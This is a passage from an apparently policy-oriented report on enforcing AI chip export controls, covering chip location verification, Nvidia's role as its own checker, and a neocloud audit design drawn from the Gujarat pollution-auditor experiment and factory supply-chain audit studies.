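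Nvidia's objection is strong against a kill switch, which a hacker might trigger, but much weaker against a chip that only responds to a location check. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip. The objection would apply to two other ideas, however. Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips verify a licence before they can operate, and *5G CATS* proposes building enforcement into the hardware.

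Even read-only monitoring can leak information about chips. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found more than 12,000 chips through monitoring systems that operators had left open to the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). The leaks involved a different Nvidia tool, though Fleet Intelligence uses some of the same underlying software. The exposed chips included 32 Nvidia B300s at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that such an address "is not definitive" about the hardware's location and that the finding did not establish a violation. Measuring how long a chip takes to return a signed answer would give firmer evidence of its location than an internet address.

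A neocloud may also not want Nvidia to know how busy its chips are. Nvidia runs its own cloud service and could use the workload figures to judge how well a customer's business is doing. But a location check needs only the chip's identity, the time and the delay, so Nvidia could let customers send those and withhold the rest.

Foreign governments may resent a system that reports the location of their countries' computers to an American company and, through audits, to an American agency. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, asks whether the rest of the world can accept the risks of US tracking and remote shutdown. However, *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose more about who buys its chips, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports. Malaysia might feel differently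 about constant reports from its data centres than about information on buyers. Letting the host country run some of the landmark servers would give it the same information as the Americans.

### Nvidia as the checker of its own sales

Nvidia made the chips, certifies their keys, runs the servers that verify the answers and signs the reports. It also earns money when a customer passes, and it has publicly argued that smuggling hardly matters. In October, it told Tom's Hardware that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent". Around the end of that month, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. About a month later, he testified that Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed.

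In Nvidia's defence, it could build the integrity check more easily than anyone else, because the check depends on keys inside its chips. A signed answer is also harder to distort than a visitor's impression, since anyone with the right certificate can verify the signature. The system is weakest where outsiders can't verify it, above all in the list of chips sold and the decision about what to do when some stop reporting.

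BIS could take over some of this without building its own system. It could demand the serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers, receive the signed answers directly, and run a few landmark servers to compare its own timings with Nvidia's. Avellar and Grunewald would also let independent auditors do much of the checking, but BIS has no scheme for accrediting them.

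## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

Independent auditors could check a data centre's customers as well as its chips, but a firm that relies on their reports needs some reason to think the auditors are honest. The company being audited usually hires the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Four economists measured how much this matters by changing how factories in the Indian state of Gujarat got their pollution auditors.

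### The old system

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a scheme that the Gujarat High Court set up in 1996. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three different seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

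The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, and doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

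### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system, and the rest kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
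3. Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Towards the end, the colleges visited a sample of factories under the old system without warning the auditors. Their readings showed how false the ordinary reports were. For soot and dust, auditors reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors put 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges put 19% there. A reading slightly under the limit probably attracts less attention than a very low one.

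Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This evidence is weaker than the evidence on false reports. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

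The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's practice of reserving severe penalties mainly for extreme violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% above the limit.

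### What the experiment can and cannot separate

The same factories got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few factories to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor paid from the pool can still win business by being lenient if the factory chooses the auditor, and an auditor chosen by someone else can't do the work if the fee is too low to cover it.

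The experiment also provides some separate evidence on paying auditors for accuracy. Pollution readings from auditors under the new system had been falling, but they rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Everyone under the new system got the bonus at the same time, however, so something else could have caused the jump.

The experiment rules out the explanation that the new system attracted better auditors. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 did in the second, and these firms reported more honestly under the new system. This may be the most useful result for a firm deciding whether to rely on an audit. A well-known auditor's name is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same auditor may behave differently depending on who chose it and whether anyone will check its work.

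Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that the revised scheme also included set fees and rechecks by academics. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

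### Seventeen thousand factory audits

A much larger study, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), looked at auditors who check working conditions for international brands. It covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009, looking for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits.

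The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so that lasting differences between factories would not distort the results. They also adjusted for the year, the size of the audit team and how many times the factory had been audited. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

| Difference between audits | Difference in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
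| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken seven more courses | About one more |
| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No significant difference |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

This was not an experiment, and nobody reinspected the factories to count the violations that auditors had missed. A team might have reported fewer violations because it was lenient or because conditions had improved. Still, the results on payment and repeat visits fit the idea that auditors go easier on a factory when they want to keep a client or have grown used to the place.

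The 8% difference is much smaller than the 80% in Gujarat. The two studies measured different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but one plausible reason for the gap is that having the brand pay changed only one of the auditor's incentives. Still, no second team rechecked the auditor's work.

It would also be a mistake to conclude that chip sellers should pay for audits of neoclouds, because a seller loses a sale if the neocloud fails the audit. A clothing brand pays for audits partly because it fears a scandal, and it can often buy shirts elsewhere if a factory fails. When Supermicro was the seller, one of its managers allegedly arranged for a friendly employee to audit the customer.

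### A design for auditing a neocloud's customer checks

The design below is an inference from pollution and factory audits, and its effect on cloud companies is unknown.

| Decision | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Who assigns the auditor | BIS, or a body it supervises, draws one at random from accredited firms that do no other work for the neocloud or its suppliers |
| Who pays | A central pool, funded by a levy on exported chips, pays a fixed fee |
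| Which files the auditor reads | Those of every reseller, every customer with 100 or more H100s or the equivalent, and 60 others chosen at random |
| What the auditor tests | Ownership, payments and usage, against records the auditor obtains from outside the neocloud |
| What a second auditor repeats | A random 20% of the files, without warning |
| Who sees the report | BIS sees everything; chip sellers see the results without customers' names |
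| What follows a failure | A deadline for missing paperwork; a halt to new chips for a concealed restricted customer |

The levy could be small. To use invented figures, if 200 neoclouds each needed a $200,000 audit, a 0.1% levy on $40 billion of chips would cover the $40 million total.

Changing audit firms every year would be wasteful, because each new auditor has to learn how a neocloud keeps its records. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have this kind of learning to do. The finding on repeat visits suggests a compromise, in which the audit firm stays for two years but sends different people in the second.

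The auditor should choose the files from billing and machine records instead of asking the neocloud to select them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a related check in which the provider adds up each customer's computing use and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed. Any hours not tied to a listed customer would need an explanation. Because the neocloud produces these records itself, the auditor should also compare them with an outside count of running chips, such as one from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence.

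The sample of 60 would work well for one purpose and badly for another. Suppose the neocloud has 400 small customers and has made a serious mistake in 5% of their files. The chance that the sample includes at least one of these is about

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%.

But if only one of the 400 is a front for a restricted company, the chance of picking it is 60/400, or 15%. A random sample can show whether the neocloud generally checks its customers properly, but it will usually miss a single front. The auditor should therefore read the files of all the large customers and resellers. A restricted company needs 758 H100s to cross BIS's threshold, so it would have to rent through one of them or spread its work over at least eight small accounts.

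For each file, the auditor would get the company's registration and ownership records directly from the registry, ask the bank to confirm who pays the bills, and compare the customer's computing use with its stated business. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) advises auditors to consider who supplied each document and what pressures that person was under. A certificate from the customer and the neocloud's summary of it count as one piece of evidence. The auditor's report would give results for individual files, unlike the yearly certificate in US banking.

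The second auditor should come from a group that never does first audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Otherwise, firms that take turns checking each other might both be lenient. An auditor whose files repeatedly fail the second audit should lose pay and then its accreditation.

A missing audit should count as a failure. Roughly 30% of the factories in Gujarat submitted no report in a given year, and the researchers suspected that especially dirty ones were avoiding audits. The penalties also have to be large enough to matter, or neoclouds may hardly change their behavior, as happened with the moderately dirty factories.

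### How existing audits and proposals compare

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined chipmakers' compliance with export controls in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). It recommended that chipmakers audit all their distributors' compliance every year, according to Kharon's *Senate Calls Out Semiconductor Industry for Weak Export Control Compliance*. Such an audit would cover the distributor's customer files but not necessarily those of the neocloud that eventually buys the chips.

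*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, published by Grunewald and Onni Aarne in March 2026, is the most developed proposal for outside auditors. It suggests requiring importers of AI chips to hire an auditor accredited by BIS. The auditors would visit data centres at random to look for missing chips. About 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 an inspection. That may be enough to look at servers, but tracing the owners of a neocloud's customers would probably cost much more.

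In this proposal the importer hires the auditor, as the factory did in Gujarat. BIS would approve the auditors' plans and could penalise auditors who did not carry them out, which should help if BIS has the staff to watch them. But Gujarat's auditors also needed official certification and could lose it, and they still filed false reports. A modest change would be to keep the accreditation but have BIS assign the auditors and collect the fees.

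Avellar and Grunewald propose a separate audit of exporters' customer checks. An accredited auditor or a screening company would report on each large buyer's owners, sites and intended use. BIS would automatically compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find buyers whose reports were missing, and its staff would review the riskiest ones. This comparison would be a good way to catch an exporter that leaves out a customer. But the proposal does not include repeating a sample of the auditors' work, so a complete but false report could pass. The proposal covers companies that buy chips, while the design above covers those that rent them.

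Other proposals rely on officials instead of private auditors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators inspect cloud providers' customer records and usage logs. This would remove the auditor's commercial interest, but governments would need enough inspectors. Grunewald reports that BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled goods. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department audit found officials were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up.

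Some cloud companies may develop their own arrangements. G42, for example, is working on a framework to make the use of its computing power more transparent, according to Avellar and Grunewald. A firm that wanted to rely on the framework would need to ask who chooses the assessor and whether anyone repeats the assessor's work.

### Customer lists and qualified auditors

The auditor could keep the neocloud's customer list confidential by giving the chip seller a table that identifies customers by code number, while BIS holds the names. For each customer, the table would show the country of its ultimate parent, the computing power the customer can use and the result of the check. It would also list files the auditor couldn't test. It is unclear whether BIS would accept the table as "sufficient information" under its November 2026 rule, and sellers would probably want written confirmation before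 relying on it.

The neocloud's contracts would also have to let the auditor see customer records. Customers may accept this more readily from an accounting firm than from a US agency. If a foreign government objected to BIS holding customers' names, that country's regulator could keep them and answer specific questions from BIS, though BIS would then be relying on that regulator.

Finding enough good auditors may be harder. The work requires knowledge of export law, cloud billing records and corporate registries in several languages, and few people are likely to know all three. Grunewald suggests using the large accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas. They have staff in many countries, but the training results suggest that general education is a poor substitute for courses in the specific work.

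Better pay would help attract auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed, probably because the fee covered the cost of a real audit. But random assignment requires several candidates without conflicts of interest. If just four firms can do the work and three of them advise the neocloud or Nvidia, only the fourth is eligible.

Screening software could reduce the work because it searches company records much faster than a person can. Avellar and Grunewald caution that it may miss a sophisticated buyer if its data are incomplete or old. The second auditor should also use a different database from the first.

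### When both audits can be wrong

A second team can sample waste water from the same outlet and get roughly the right answer, even if the factory lied to the first team. But when a customer has hidden its real owner behind a nominee (someone who holds shares on another's behalf), the second auditor may find the same false name in the same registry and repeat the first auditor's mistake.

This weakens the threat that keeps the first auditor honest. Suppose an auditor could gain $50,000 by ignoring signs of a hidden owner, and would lose $1 million of future work if a second audit exposed it (both figures invented). With a 20% chance of a second audit that always finds the truth, the expected loss is

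0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000,

so cheating doesn't pay. If the second audit finds the hidden owner only one time in ten, the expected loss is $20,000, and cheating does pay.

Paying auditors for accuracy is also harder with customer checks than it was in Gujarat. There, over 40% of the readings exceeded the limit, so an auditor who approved everyone would soon disagree with the colleges. But if only 1% of a neocloud's customers are hiding a restricted owner, an auditor who approves every file without reading it will be right 99% of the time, and a bonus for agreeing with the second auditor would reward that.

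A second auditor can recheck some parts of a customer check, much as they could recheck a waste water measurement. They can establish whether the file existed before the neocloud opened the account, whether the registry showed what the first auditor wrote, and how many chips the customer used. The Gujarat design should therefore work fairly well against fabricated or careless audits, which are probably common, and much less well against a skilled front company.

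BIS could address part of the remaining problem with test customers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They considered repeated measurements a good substitute when monitoring pollution, but the original scheme may be better for detecting hidden owners. BIS could set up a company with a concealed link to a restricted parent, have it rent chips from a neocloud, and see whether the neocloud or its auditor discovered the link. Findley, Nielson and Sharman used real shell companies in a similar way to test banks. Because BIS would already know about the link, it could measure how many such customers each firm misses. The results would cover only the kinds of concealment BIS had thought of, and neoclouds would have to agree to the tests as a condition of buying chips.
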